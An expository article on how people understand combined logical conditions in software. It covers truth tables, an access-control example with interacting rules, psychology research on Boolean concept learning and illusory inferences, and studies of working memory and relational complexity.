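# Limits of human comprehension of interacting logic in software

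## Conditions, truth tables and second-order effects

Program comprehension, the work of reading a program and finding out what it does, takes up a good part of a programmer's day. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) cites a survey in which 95% of developers said that understanding code was an important part of their job. Part of the difficulty of understanding code is logical. What a program does depends on conditions, which are statements that are either true or false when the program checks them, such as "this user owns this document". People have little trouble with one condition, but both beginners and skilled programmers begin to lose track when several conditions jointly determine the result.

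### AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR

Programmers combine conditions with a few logical words. NOT turns true into false and false into true. AND gives true only when both conditions are true. OR gives true when at least one is true. XOR (exclusive OR) gives true when exactly one is true.

| A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | false |
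| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | false |

This is a truth table, a list of every combination of true and false for a set of conditions, with the result for each.

The English word "or" can be inclusive (one or both) or exclusive (one but not both), and readers have to infer which is meant from context. *Logic*, a textbook chapter (Liben-Nowell, 2021), gives the example of a job applicant who can be reached by email or phone and is free for a day-long interview on October 8th in Minneapolis or Hong Kong. An employer may both email and call, but the applicant cannot spend the same day in both cities. In programming languages, OR is always inclusive. *Not Easy To Understand*, a doctoral thesis on logical expressions in code (Baron, 2025), cites two groups of researchers who found students reading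 it as exclusive, although one group also thought that students understand the simple operators correctly by intuition.

### A rule for opening a document

Suppose that a document-sharing system has this line of code to decide whether a user may open a document:

`access = (owner or shared) and not locked`

Here "owner" means the user owns the document, "shared" means the owner has shared it with this user, and "locked" means the system is currently blocking this user's access to it. Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

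| owner | shared | locked | access |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | no |
| true | true | false | **yes** |
| true | false | true | no |
| true | false | false | **yes** |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | true | false | **yes** |
| false | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | no |

Three of the eight rows give access. Most people can work that out without the table, but truth tables can also be used to compare rules that look different. *Propositions*, a chapter of an MIT course text, gives the example of a line of code that runs some instructions if x is greater than 0, or if x is not greater than 0 and y is greater than 100. Its truth table has the same last column as the table for "x is greater than 0 or y is greater than 100". The two versions behave identically, so a programmer can replace the longer one with the shorter.

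### Where "locked" comes from

The access line treats "locked" as a plain fact. Somewhere else in the program, perhaps in a file that another team maintains, a second line works it out:

`locked = suspended or (hold and not admin)`

The system locks a user out if the user's account is suspended, or if the document is under a hold (a legal freeze, say) and the user is not an administrator. This line looks no harder than the first, with three conditions and the same three logical words. Its truth table has eight rows, and the user is locked out in five of them.

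Together, however, the two lines make access depend on five conditions: owner, shared, suspended, hold and admin. The full truth table has 32 rows. Folded up, with the conditions behind "locked" down the side and the other two across the top, it looks like this:

| suspended | hold | admin | locked | owner and shared | owner only | shared only | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
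| false | false | true | false | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| false | true | false | true | no | no | no | no |
| false | true | true | false | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| true | false | false | true | no | no | no | no |
| true | false | true | true | no | no | no | no |
| true | true | false | true | no | no | no | no |
| true | true | true | true | no | no | no | no |

Nine of the 32 combinations give access.

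Each added condition doubles the number of rows in a truth table, because every existing row splits into one where the new condition is true and one where it is false. The table for a rule with n conditions therefore has 2^n rows, which is 1,024 for ten conditions and more than a million for twenty. The number of possible rules grows much faster. Each row can independently have either result, so n conditions allow 2^(2^n) different rules.

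Two conditions allow 16 different rules, including AND, OR and XOR. Three conditions allow 256, and four allow 65,536. The full access rule has five conditions, so it is one of about 4.3 billion possible rules.

These counts of possibilities are only a rough guide to how hard a rule is for a person. Liben-Nowell gives another example, a college's password policy. A password must have at least eight characters, the user must not have used it before, and it must contain at least three of four kinds of character (lowercase letters, uppercase letters, digits and everything else). These six conditions produce a table of 64 rows, five of which satisfy the policy. Yet people choose passwords under such policies without drawing up the table, presumably because "at least three of four" is a familiar idea that summarizes much of it.

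### Interactions and second-order effects

In the access rule, sharing a document with someone changes that person's access only if they do not already own the document and the system has not locked them out. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on the value of another. An n-way interaction is one in which n conditions must be considered together to know the result.

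A reader can easily miss an interaction, as administrator status shows. Making a user an administrator gives them access to a document only if the document is under a hold, the account is not suspended, and the user either owns the document or has it through sharing. These other four conditions have sixteen combinations, and in thirteen of them administrator status has no effect on access. Someone who tried three of the sixteen at random would see no effect about half the time, and might reasonably conclude that administrator status and access are unrelated. The effect of administrator status depends on all four other conditions, so this program of two short lines contains a five-way interaction.

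Suppose a programmer deletes "and not admin" from the second line, so that a hold applies to everybody. This directly changes "locked", which is now true in six of its eight rows instead of five. It also reduces the number of combinations that give access from nine to six. Administrators can no longer open held documents that they own or that others have shared with them, even though the access line is the same as before. This is a second-order effect, meaning one that a change causes through something else it has altered.

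Most software teams try to catch such consequences in code review, in which a second programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer usually reads a diff, which shows the changed lines and often a few unchanged lines around them. The diff for this change would show the line about locks. If the access line is in another file, the diff would not show it, and the reviewer would have to know about it or look for it.

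Researchers count links of this sort as part of understanding a program. Feitelson cites a 1980s definition by Littman and colleagues, under which a person who understands a program knows the objects it manipulates, the actions it performs, its functional components and the causal interactions between those components. He also cites Brooks's suggestion that large systems are difficult because they can be in so many states.

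### Tracing and general understanding

A person might want to know two different things about the access rule. The first is what happens in a particular case. For example, a user might own a document that nobody has shared with her, with her account in good standing, the document under a hold, and no administrator rights. The hold applies and she has no exemption, so "locked" is true. She is the owner, but the access line also requires "not locked", so the rule denies her access. Working out what code does for one given input is called tracing.

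The other is a question such as "Who can open a document that is under a hold?" The answer is administrators whose accounts are in good standing and who own the document or have had it shared with them. A single trace can't give this answer. It requires general understanding, which means knowing what the code does for all possible inputs. Baron, who worked with Feitelson, also distinguishes following code for a specific input from generalising over all inputs, and calls the second "comprehension".

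A person can trace a program correctly many times and still lack a general understanding of it. In a cautionary example from *Propositions*, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41. A patient reader can avoid this problem by tracing every row of a 32-row truth table, but few programs are that small.

Memory is one likely reason why the general question is harder. People use working memory to hold and combine a small amount of information while thinking. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a recent review, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Psychologists first put its capacity at about seven chunks and later at about four. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned to treat as one. In tracing, the reader can replace "suspended, hold, admin"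 with a single value for "locked" and forget the rest. To answer the general question, the reader has to keep several cases in mind at once and relate them. Psychologists have separately measured how many variables people can relate in a single step.

### Dijkstra's statement of the problem

Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argues in "On our inability to do much", the opening section of *Notes on Structured Programming*, that people habitually treat differences in scale as unimportant. They see that they can do a thing once, and then twice, and persuade themselves that they can do it any number of times. In his view, a program a thousand times larger is a different kind of object. He writes that "as a slow-witted human being I have a very small head", and he thinks programmers should respect this limitation rather than ignore it.

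He then showed why checking every case would not help. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who wants to be sure of the circuit therefore has to reason about its structure. Reasoning case by case, which he called enumerative reasoning, is sound but "does not go very far". He wanted programmers to rely mainly on abstraction, which means naming an operation and using it for what it does while disregarding how it works.

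In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, Dijkstra calculated how much abstraction can reduce the reasoning needed to understand a program. A program of N if-statements in a row, each choosing between two actions, has 2^N routes of N steps each, so a reader who follows every route needs N × 2^N steps of reasoning. A reader who first establishes what each if-statement does as a whole needs two steps per statement, one for each branch, and then N more steps to combine the results, for a total of 3N. For ten if-statements, the first method takes 10,240 steps and the second takes 30.

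The name "locked" is an abstraction of this kind. Someone who checks the two lines separately has two tables of eight rows to check, 16 rows instead of 32. But this saves work only if what each part does can be stated briefly and the statement can be relied on. Dijkstra noted that the work explodes again if the description of each part is unwieldy. Even then, a reader of the access rule who takes "locked" on trust cannot see that a change to administrators' exemption will shut some of them out of their own documents.

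In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra supposed that, with abstraction, the effort of understanding a program need not grow faster than the program's length. He called this an assumption that experience had not so far disproved. He had tried his methods only on fairly small programs, and he apologised to professional psychologists for his amateurish remarks on thinking. Although he counted cases exactly, he had only an impression of how much a person can keep in mind. It remains an empirical question how many interacting conditions people, including good programmers, can keep track of, and what helps them when there are more.

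The question matters more now that AI systems write much of the code that people have to approve. AI generated 75% of new code at Google by April 2026, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026), and over 90% of code contributions at the AI company Anthropic that September, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Infobae, 2026). Reviewers of such code did not work out its conditions themselves. In a survey sponsored by an AI review vendor, only 26% of engineers and engineering leaders were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, according to *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026).

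## Why some small truth tables are harder than others

One truth table can be much harder for people than another with the same number of rows. Psychologists began to study this in the 1950s and 1960s by asking how people learn categories that depend on AND, OR and NOT. They mostly used simple shapes instead of programs, so participants needed no special knowledge. The tables were small enough that an experiment could cover every kind of rule of a given size.

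### Shepard's six types

In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used objects that differed in three features, such as size, colour and shape. Each feature had two possible values, so there were eight objects. Participants had to learn which four belonged to a category.

There are 70 ways to pick four objects out of eight. Many of them are the same problem with different labels, since "all the large ones" has the same logic as "all the small ones" or "all the black ones". Grouping these together leaves six types. The table gives one example of each, with A, B and C standing for the three conditions (A might be "the object is large").

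| A | B | C | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | **yes** |
| true | true | false | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| true | false | true | **yes** | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| true | false | false | **yes** | no | **yes** | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| false | true | true | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
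| false | true | false | no | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| false | false | true | no | **yes** | no | no | no | **yes** |
| false | false | false | no | **yes** | no | no | no | no |

Type I depends on A alone. Type II gives yes when A and B are both true or both false, whatever C is. The other four types depend on all three conditions. Type III gives the value of B when C is true and the value of A when C is false. Type IV gives yes when at least two of the conditions are true. Type V gives the value of A unless B and C are both true, in which case it gives the opposite. Type VI gives yes when an odd number of the conditions are true.

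Type VI is what mathematicians call parity. The result depends on whether the number of true conditions is odd or even, so changing any one condition always changes the result. Electricians can wire a hall light this way, so that a person at any of three doors can always switch it on or off. Knowing only two of the conditions doesn't help predict the result. Parity is also a very pure three-way interaction. When B and C match, making A true changes the result from no to yes, and when they differ, from yes to no.

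*The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013), a review article, describes how Shepard and his colleagues varied the task. In one experiment, participants saw the objects one at a time, guessed, and gradually learned the category. In two others, they saw all eight at once with the answers, and had to remember the category and put it into a rule. The results were much the same each time. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equal, and finally type VI. Later researchers have found this order many times.

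Type II's place in the order of difficulty is less certain than that of the other types. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, cite experiments by Kurtz and others in which type II was easier than types III to V only if the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or focus on particular features. Type II was harder than those types for young children, for four rhesus monkeys, and for adults shown objects differing in features that are hard to separate by eye, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

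Pape and colleagues explain the two orders by how much uncertainty remains when a person knows none, one or two of the three conditions. They measure the uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and add the three amounts. In type II, a person who knows A and B knows the answer, but a person who knows A and C, or B and C, can only guess. The total is 2 bits for someone who looks at the right pair and about 2.67 on average over all the pairs. In type IV every pair is equally useful, so the total is about 2.31 either way. Type II is therefore easier than type IV only for people who find out that they can ignore C. Someone reading an unfamiliar program also has to find out which conditions to ignore, so the order for adults with neatly separated features may be the more favourable one.

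### The shortest equivalent formula

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category's difficulty is proportional to the length of the shortest formula for it, which would explain the order of the six types. The formulas use AND, OR and NOT, and their length is the number of times they mention a condition, including repeats.

The access rule from the previous section can show how this works. Three of its eight rows give access, and a formula that simply lists those rows mentions conditions nine times:

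`(owner and shared and not locked) or (owner and not shared and not locked) or (not owner and shared and not locked)`

The first two rows differ only in "shared". If the user is the owner and the document is not locked, sharing makes no difference, so the two rows can merge. That leaves five mentions:

`(owner and not locked) or (not owner and shared and not locked)`

The first row can also merge with the third, since those two differ only in "owner". Using it a second time does no harm, and now there are four mentions:

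`(owner and not locked) or (shared and not locked)`

Both parts contain "not locked", which the formula needs only once:

`(owner or shared) and not locked`

This has three mentions, and nothing shorter is possible because all three conditions affect the result.

Listing the four yes rows for any of Shepard's types takes twelve mentions of a condition, three per row. Type I can be shortened to one mention and type II to four. In type VI, no two yes rows differ in only one condition, so no rows can merge, and factoring out common parts saves only two mentions. Feldman's lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues had found.

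By this measure, a rule with a larger table can also be simpler than one with a smaller table. The full access rule, with "locked" written out, has five conditions and 32 rows, but a formula for it needs to mention each condition only once, so its length is five. That is half the length for parity with three conditions, which has only eight rows. Feldman tested no rules with more than four conditions, so the experiments don't show whether people would find the access rule easier.

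Feldman's experiment covered 41 types of rule. Each rule split a group of objects into two sets, examples and non-examples, and the experiment included every type with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller set. The objects were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in number, size, shape and shading. Participants saw all the examples of a new species in the top half of a computer screen and all the non-examples in the bottom half, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas again in random order and pressed a button to say whether each one belonged to the species. There were six groups of 20 to 57 people, and each group worked on one family of rules. He tested most of the types in two versions, one with the smaller set as the examples and one with the larger set, which made 76 rules in all.

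People made more mistakes as the shortest formula grew longer, and fewer when the examples they had to learn were the smaller set. Together these two factors explained about half of the variance in accuracy between the rules. Formula length alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variance within each family, although two of the families contained only three types, and it is easy to fit three points well. Feldman acknowledged that much remained unexplained, especially for rules with four features.

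Feldman used the effect of the smaller set to explain in a new way an old finding, that people learn AND categories more easily than OR categories. The two formulas are equally long, and each separates one row of a four-row table from the other three. That row is a yes for AND and a no for OR. The two lines of the access program differ in the same way. The shortest formula for each has three mentions, but "access" is true in three of the eight rows and "locked" is true in five. Based on Feldman's results, people should find the "locked" line slightly harder to learn from examples.

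Feldman's participants had to find a rule from examples within seconds, whereas a programmer reading code usually has the rule and has to work out the cases. Formula length may affect the difficulty of both tasks, but his experiment tested only the first.

### Which formula counts as the shortest?

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird object that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible, as several other researchers had pointed out. He had found them with rules of thumb, because finding the shortest formula is in general too much work even for a computer. Type III is one of the mistakes. In the notation of the table above, Feldman's formula was equivalent to this one, with six mentions:

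`(A and (B or not C)) or (not A and B and C)`

He had merged the three yes rows in which A is true and left the fourth by itself. Merging the rows in pairs gives a formula with four:

`(A and not C) or (B and C)`

The formula for type IV also shrinks, from six mentions to five. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's corrected lengths for types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Types II and III now have the same length, although people in the original experiments found type II easier. Types III, IV and V now have different lengths, but people found them about equally hard. The corrected lengths predict people's performance much less well than Feldman's did.

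Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also see no good reason to allow only AND, OR and NOT. If XOR is allowed too, parity, the hardest of the six types, can be written as "A XOR B XOR C", which has only three variable mentions. Types III and IV still need at least four. They note that the effect of the smaller set by itself accounted for almost 20% of the variance, out of the 50% that Feldman explained. They also doubt that people construct shortest formulas in their heads, because the procedure is so complicated.

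The choice of logical operators matters even more when there are more conditions. With nine operators, eight symbols are enough to write any of the 65,536 rules for four conditions, according to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*. With only OR and NOT, some rules need as many as 35. To predict difficulty from formula length, researchers therefore have to know which operators people think with.

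Researchers disagree about how often experiments can reveal which logical operators people think with. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, designed large learning experiments to identify them. People's answers best fitted a rich set of operators, with more than the minimum needed to express every rule. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik are more pessimistic, citing simulations in which Carcassi and Szymanik generated learning data from a known set of operators and then tried to recover the set from the data. This worked in well under 1% of the simulated experiments, mostly where there were few operators and the learner strongly preferred simple rules. A carefully designed experiment may do better, but ordinary learning data will rarely identify the operators.

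Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest measuring a rule's difficulty by how quickly neural networks learn it, since this does not require a list of operators. In their experiments, networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". Adding an item to a collection can make "at least 4" true but never false, whereas a third item makes the other rule false and a sixth makes it true again. In another recent study they cite, adults learning an invented word for a quantity showed a similar preference. This suggests that people have particular trouble with a condition whose effect can reverse, as every condition's effect does in parity.

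Length still affects which rules people learn. Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021), in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, showed 100 people online sets of boxes containing symbols, chosen so that two different rules fitted every box. They then showed new boxes for which the two rules gave different answers, to find out which rule each person had learned. In one round, one rule was as simple as "contains both of these two symbols", while the other's shortest formula had a length of 15, counting operators as well as conditions. Nobody used the longer rule, but the difference was so large that almost any measure of simplicity would have predicted this. People also tended to keep using symbols that had helped them in earlier rounds.

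Similarly, someone who knows a program only from familiar cases may have settled on a short rule that fits all of them but fails elsewhere. This can easily happen with administrator status in the access program.

### Counting possibilities instead of symbols

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think that people represent a category as a set of possibilities rather than as a formula. Their account comes from Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, in which each model represents one possibility. A person starts with one model for each yes row, then merges models that differ only in an irrelevant condition. The number of models that remain predicts how hard the category is.

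The access rule begins with three models, one for each row that gives access. The two in which the user is the owner merge into "owner, not locked", and the third remains "not owner, shared, not locked", leaving two models. This is like the first step in reducing a formula, but the person doesn't have to go on to find the shortest expression for the whole.

For Shepard's types I to VI, the final numbers of models are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Parity (type VI) is the hardest because none of its four models can merge. Like the corrected formulas, the count gives types II and III the same difficulty, so it does not exactly match the original order. This mismatch may matter less than it once seemed to, given the later evidence that type II is not always easier than type III.

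The account's advantage is clearer in Feldman's larger set of 76 rules, where the number of models explained 57% of the variance. That is about 8 percentage points more than Feldman's improved 2006 measure and 15 more than a measure based on how similar a category's members are to one another. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, who were comparing their own theory with its rivals, concede that the number of models and Feldman's newer measure each explained some differences that the other did not.

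They also looked at how people describe rules in their own words. In a 2011 experiment, they used three switches to control a light and asked participants to work out when it came on. Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues, who later reanalysed the results, describe the procedure in *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts* (2022). Each of 28 students worked on nine rules, starting each one with all the switches off. The student changed the switches with numbered buttons, submitted the combination, and saw whether the light came on. Students could try as many combinations as they wanted but could not take notes. When they thought they understood the rule, they wrote it on paper.

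Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible formulas using AND, OR and NOT. Most listed alternatives joined by "or", as one would expect if people think in separate possibilities. Many also used ideas that are awkward to express with logical words, such as two switches being "in the same position" or the number of switches turned to the right.

Such ideas can make a hard rule easy. In one case the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". A formula for this with AND, OR and NOT has at least six mentions, because each switch must appear once as on and once as off. Every theory of the time predicted that people would find the rule difficult, but they did not. "All the same" is a single familiar idea, like "at least three of four" in the password policy, so people who know it do not need to think about each switch separately.

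Goodwin and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that no theory yet explains how people come up with these descriptions. A short description also doesn't always make a table easy to learn. "An odd number are on" is as brief as "all on or all off", but a person learning from examples has to think of counting, and then has to check every switch each time they apply the rule.

Most of these problems were well within people's abilities, with about 82% of the answers correct in the data that Kettner and colleagues analysed. For each theory, they set a threshold for each person, beyond which the theory predicted that the person would fail, and then checked how often the predictions were right. Predictions based on the number of mental models were the most accurate, at 87.6%. But assuming that everyone always succeeds was right 82.5% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Eight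 of the 28 students made no mistakes and nine made only one, which left little for any theory to explain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the limits of people's ability to understand rules with three conditions, though it is good evidence about how they describe such rules.

More recent work suggests that logical rules are a useful but incomplete description of what people learn. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) began with a model of a learner who weighs many possible rules by how plausible they are and how well they fit the examples. They trained a neural network to imitate that model, then trained it further on people's answers. They scored each model on how well it predicted answers the network had not seen, with scores closer to zero being better. For Shepard's types, the rule-based model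 scored −5,554, the network with both kinds of training scored −5,261, and a network trained only on people's answers scored −5,925. The ranking was the same for a set of more complex logical categories. Starting from rules evidently helped, but people also depart from the rules in ways regular enough for a network to learn.

### Why people overlook cases

Johnson-Laird's theory describes one regular way people depart from logic. It concerns people who already have a rule and must work out which cases it covers, which is closer to what a reader of code does.

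According to the theory, people save working memory by representing what is true and leaving out what is false. Johnson-Laird calls this the principle of truth. Under this principle, people think about the combinations a rule allows and not those it excludes. Within each allowed combination, they think about the parts of the rule that are true and tend to forget the parts that are false. For "there is a king or else there is an ace", where exactly one of the two is true, most people think of a king in one case and an ace in the other. They easily forget that the first case has no ace and the second has no king.

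This omission is usually harmless, but it sometimes changes the answer. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red," where "or else" again means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Most participants in one of their experiments thought that this covered red squares and other red things. The truth table allows only red things that are not square, because both parts are true of a red square.

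| red | square | "red and square" | "red" | exactly one is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | no |
| true | false | false | true | **yes** |
| false | true | false | false | no |
| false | false | false | false | no |

A red square makes both parts true, so the description excludes it and covers only red objects that aren't square. A person who imagines the first part being true pictures a red square and forgets that the second part would then have to be false, which is impossible because a red square is red. People did better when the experimenters replaced "square" with "green", because they knew that an object can't be red and green all over and dismissed the first part at once.

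In *Illusory inferences*, Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) found that this effect can be strong. In their first experiment, 16 Princeton students with no training in logic read statements about a hand of cards. In one problem, they read that if the hand had a king it had an ace, or else if it did not have a king it had an ace, and that the hand had a king. All 16 concluded that there was an ace.

This is a mistake. If "or else" means that exactly one of the two if-statements is true, then the other is false. An if-statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so there is no ace in the hand whichever of the two is false. If "or else" allows both to be true, one of them could still be false, so the students could not validly conclude anything about an ace.

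Every student also got a second problem of this kind wrong. Two control problems had similar wording, but leaving out what is false does not affect their answers, and 88% and 100% of the students got them right. The students were as confident in their wrong answers as in their answers to the control problems, averaging 4.4 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reviewer with the same difficulty would feel no doubt that might prompt a second look.

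Lance Rips, a psychologist who thinks people reason with formal rules rather than mental models, suggested that the students might have understood the problem differently. They could have read "or else" like the "else" in many programming languages, where the computer goes on to the second if-statement only when the condition in the first is false. On that reading, there must be an ace, and the students reasoned correctly.

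Johnson-Laird and Savary replied with two more experiments. In one, they told 20 visitors to a puzzle website that one of the two if-statements was true and the other was false. Fifteen still chose the answer that there was an ace. In the other, they used no if-statements. They told 40 students that only one of two statements was true. The first was that Albert or Betty (or both) is here, and the second was that Charlie or Betty (or both) is here.

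The students then learned that Albert and Charlie were definitely not here. Most of them (85%) concluded that Betty was here, but that can't be right, because her presence would make both statements true. The information is contradictory, and only 15% correctly answered that nothing follows. Given the same two statements and told that Albert and Betty were not here, 98% correctly concluded that Charlie was. On two other contradictory problems, in which "or" excluded "both", 63% and 68% answered incorrectly.

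Rips's reading cannot explain the answers about Albert, Betty and Charlie, since those problems contain no if-statements. It may still partly explain why every student made the mistake in the first experiment. The error rate was lower when the instructions ruled out his reading, but the two experiments used different people and different kinds of answer, so the rates are not directly comparable.

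Other defenders of formal rules proposed that people suppose one of the statements to be true, see what follows from it, and misapply the result. Johnson-Laird and Savary answer that people would then also make mistakes on some control problems that they in fact get right. Their own theory predicted which problems would mislead people. Johnson-Laird had found the effect by accident, when a program he had written to simulate the theory gave an answer that he at first thought was a bug.

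People make the same mistake outside the laboratory. Johnson-Laird and Savary found a professor's warning to students that either an unexcused absence would earn a grade of zero "or else" other work would count if the absence was excused. Taken literally, this means exactly one of the two policies holds, but the professor meant both. The students presumably understood him anyway, because they left out the same thing he did. If a programmer coded the warning as an XOR in a grading system, the computer would apply the literal rule.

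People can learn to avoid these mistakes. In a study that Johnson-Laird and Savary cite, people made fewer errors when they were told that only one of the statements was *false*, instead of that only one was true. In another study, which used statements with words such as "all" and "none", Yang and Johnson-Laird taught participants to check each conclusion twice, supposing first that the first statement was true and the second false, and then the reverse. After this training, participants did as well on the misleading problems as on the control problems.

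## How many conditions people can relate at once

Most of the rules in the previous section had three or four conditions, few enough to keep in mind even when the rule was hard. With more conditions, people run into limits on how much they can think about at once. Psychologists have measured two such limits, which are easy to confuse. One is the number of items a person can hold in working memory, and the other is the number they can relate to one another in a single step.

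### Holding items in mind

George Miller's 1956 paper "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two" made the limit on how many items people can hold in memory famous. His seven items were chunks. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, which has eleven letters but is only three chunks to someone who recognises AWOL, NASA and MIA.

Nelson Cowan later put the limit at four chunks, give or take one, for people who get little help from grouping or long-term memory, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored in working memory*. Psychologists still disagree about the number. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four units with the seven in a model by Juan Pascual-Leone. The gap may arise because people also use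 attention for the procedure they are carrying out, so the total depends on what the researcher counts. Differences in how long people are given to look could also contribute, although extra time made no difference to the estimates in the first three of the five experiments.

Holding an item in memory is different from using it. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) illustrates this with the example of adding 79 and 86 in one's head. A person has to consider the 9 and the 6 together, because the answer depends on both. The 5 from the resulting 15 then only has to be remembered while the person adds the tens.

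People also seem to lose track of how items are connected before they forget the items. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked participants to remember lists of words, then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. A reader of the access program might similarly remember that administrators have an exemption, but not whether it is from holds or from suspensions.

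Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) propose in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* that the limits on memory and reasoning are related but should be measured in different units. They would measure memory tasks by the number of items a person keeps active, and reasoning tasks by the number of relationships between those items.

### Relational complexity

Halford and colleagues define the relational complexity of a mental step as the number of variables a person must relate to one another in that step. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, there are two variables, money and restaurant. Suppose people also spend more on important occasions, and importance matters more when they have plenty of money. Working out the effect of importance then requires knowing how much money they have, so the relation has three variables. Hunger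 adds a fourth if it makes people extravagant except when they are really poor.

The result counts as a variable, so a rule with three conditions relates four variables, provided that a person has to consider them all together.

Formulas of the same length can differ on this measure. Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare two sets of equations in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a reply to their critics. The first set is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. The second is x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Every equation has five symbols, but in the second set a person always subtracts 1, so only the total and the answer vary. They thought the second set would probably be easier, though this was an intuition and not an experimental result.

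Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at about four variables, and called it a soft limit because estimates varied. They based this partly on research into chunks. Donald Broadbent, for example, had found in 1975 that people tend to recall things in groups of about three, and suggested that Miller's limit of seven might be the combined output of two systems holding three or four items each. Halford and colleagues reasoned that a variable, like a chunk, is an independent unit of information of any size, so the same number should apply to both.

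They also asked 30 academics and graduate students with experience of statistics to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction has three conditions and a result, which makes four variables. But people may misjudge their own abilities, and the idea that chunks and variables have the same limit was only an assumption, so the theory still needed a direct test.

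### Chunking and splitting

Adults understand some ideas that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues think adults do this by chunking and by splitting a task into steps.

Speed is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver can treat it as one variable, the position of a needle on a dial. A physics student can go on to define acceleration using speed, and force using acceleration, without ever relating more than four variables at once. However, the relations inside a chunk become temporarily unavailable. To work out what would happen to the speed if the distance doubled and the time halved, the driver has to think about distance and time again, because the needle's position doesn't show how speed depends on them.

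Chunks also take time to learn, and people learn them only if the same parts consistently go together. "Locked" can become a chunk for a programmer who often works with the access program. Learning it would be harder if another file used "locked" to mean that somebody else was editing the document.

Splitting a task means doing it in steps small enough to manage, as when people add long numbers one column at a time. The difficulty is finding the steps. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? With Sunday as day 1 and tomorrow as x, this is the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. People who know some algebra easily find that x is 4, or Wednesday, because they learned the steps for such equations at school. In the word puzzle they have to devise the steps themselves, so they must first understand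 how all the days are related.

A reader can trace one input through code by following the same steps as the computer. The code does not usually include steps for answering a general question, such as who can open a document that is under a hold. The reader has to plan those steps, and may be unable to if the relations between the conditions are too complex to take in.

### The 2005 experiment

Experimenters can test the limit directly only if they stop people from getting round it. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tried to do this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) with graphs of statistical interactions, which people can interpret correctly only by considering all the variables. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data.

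Participants looked at bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and completed a partial description of each graph to match it. Every variable had two values. In a problem about cakes, a two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, the size of this difference between carrot and chocolate cake would depend on whether the cakes were iced. In a four-way interaction, the effect of the icing would depend on whether the cakes were rich or low in fat.

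Graphs with more variables also have more bars and longer descriptions. To keep the amount of material about the same, the experimenters compared a three-way interaction, which has eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions that had eight bars in total. Likewise, they compared a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones.

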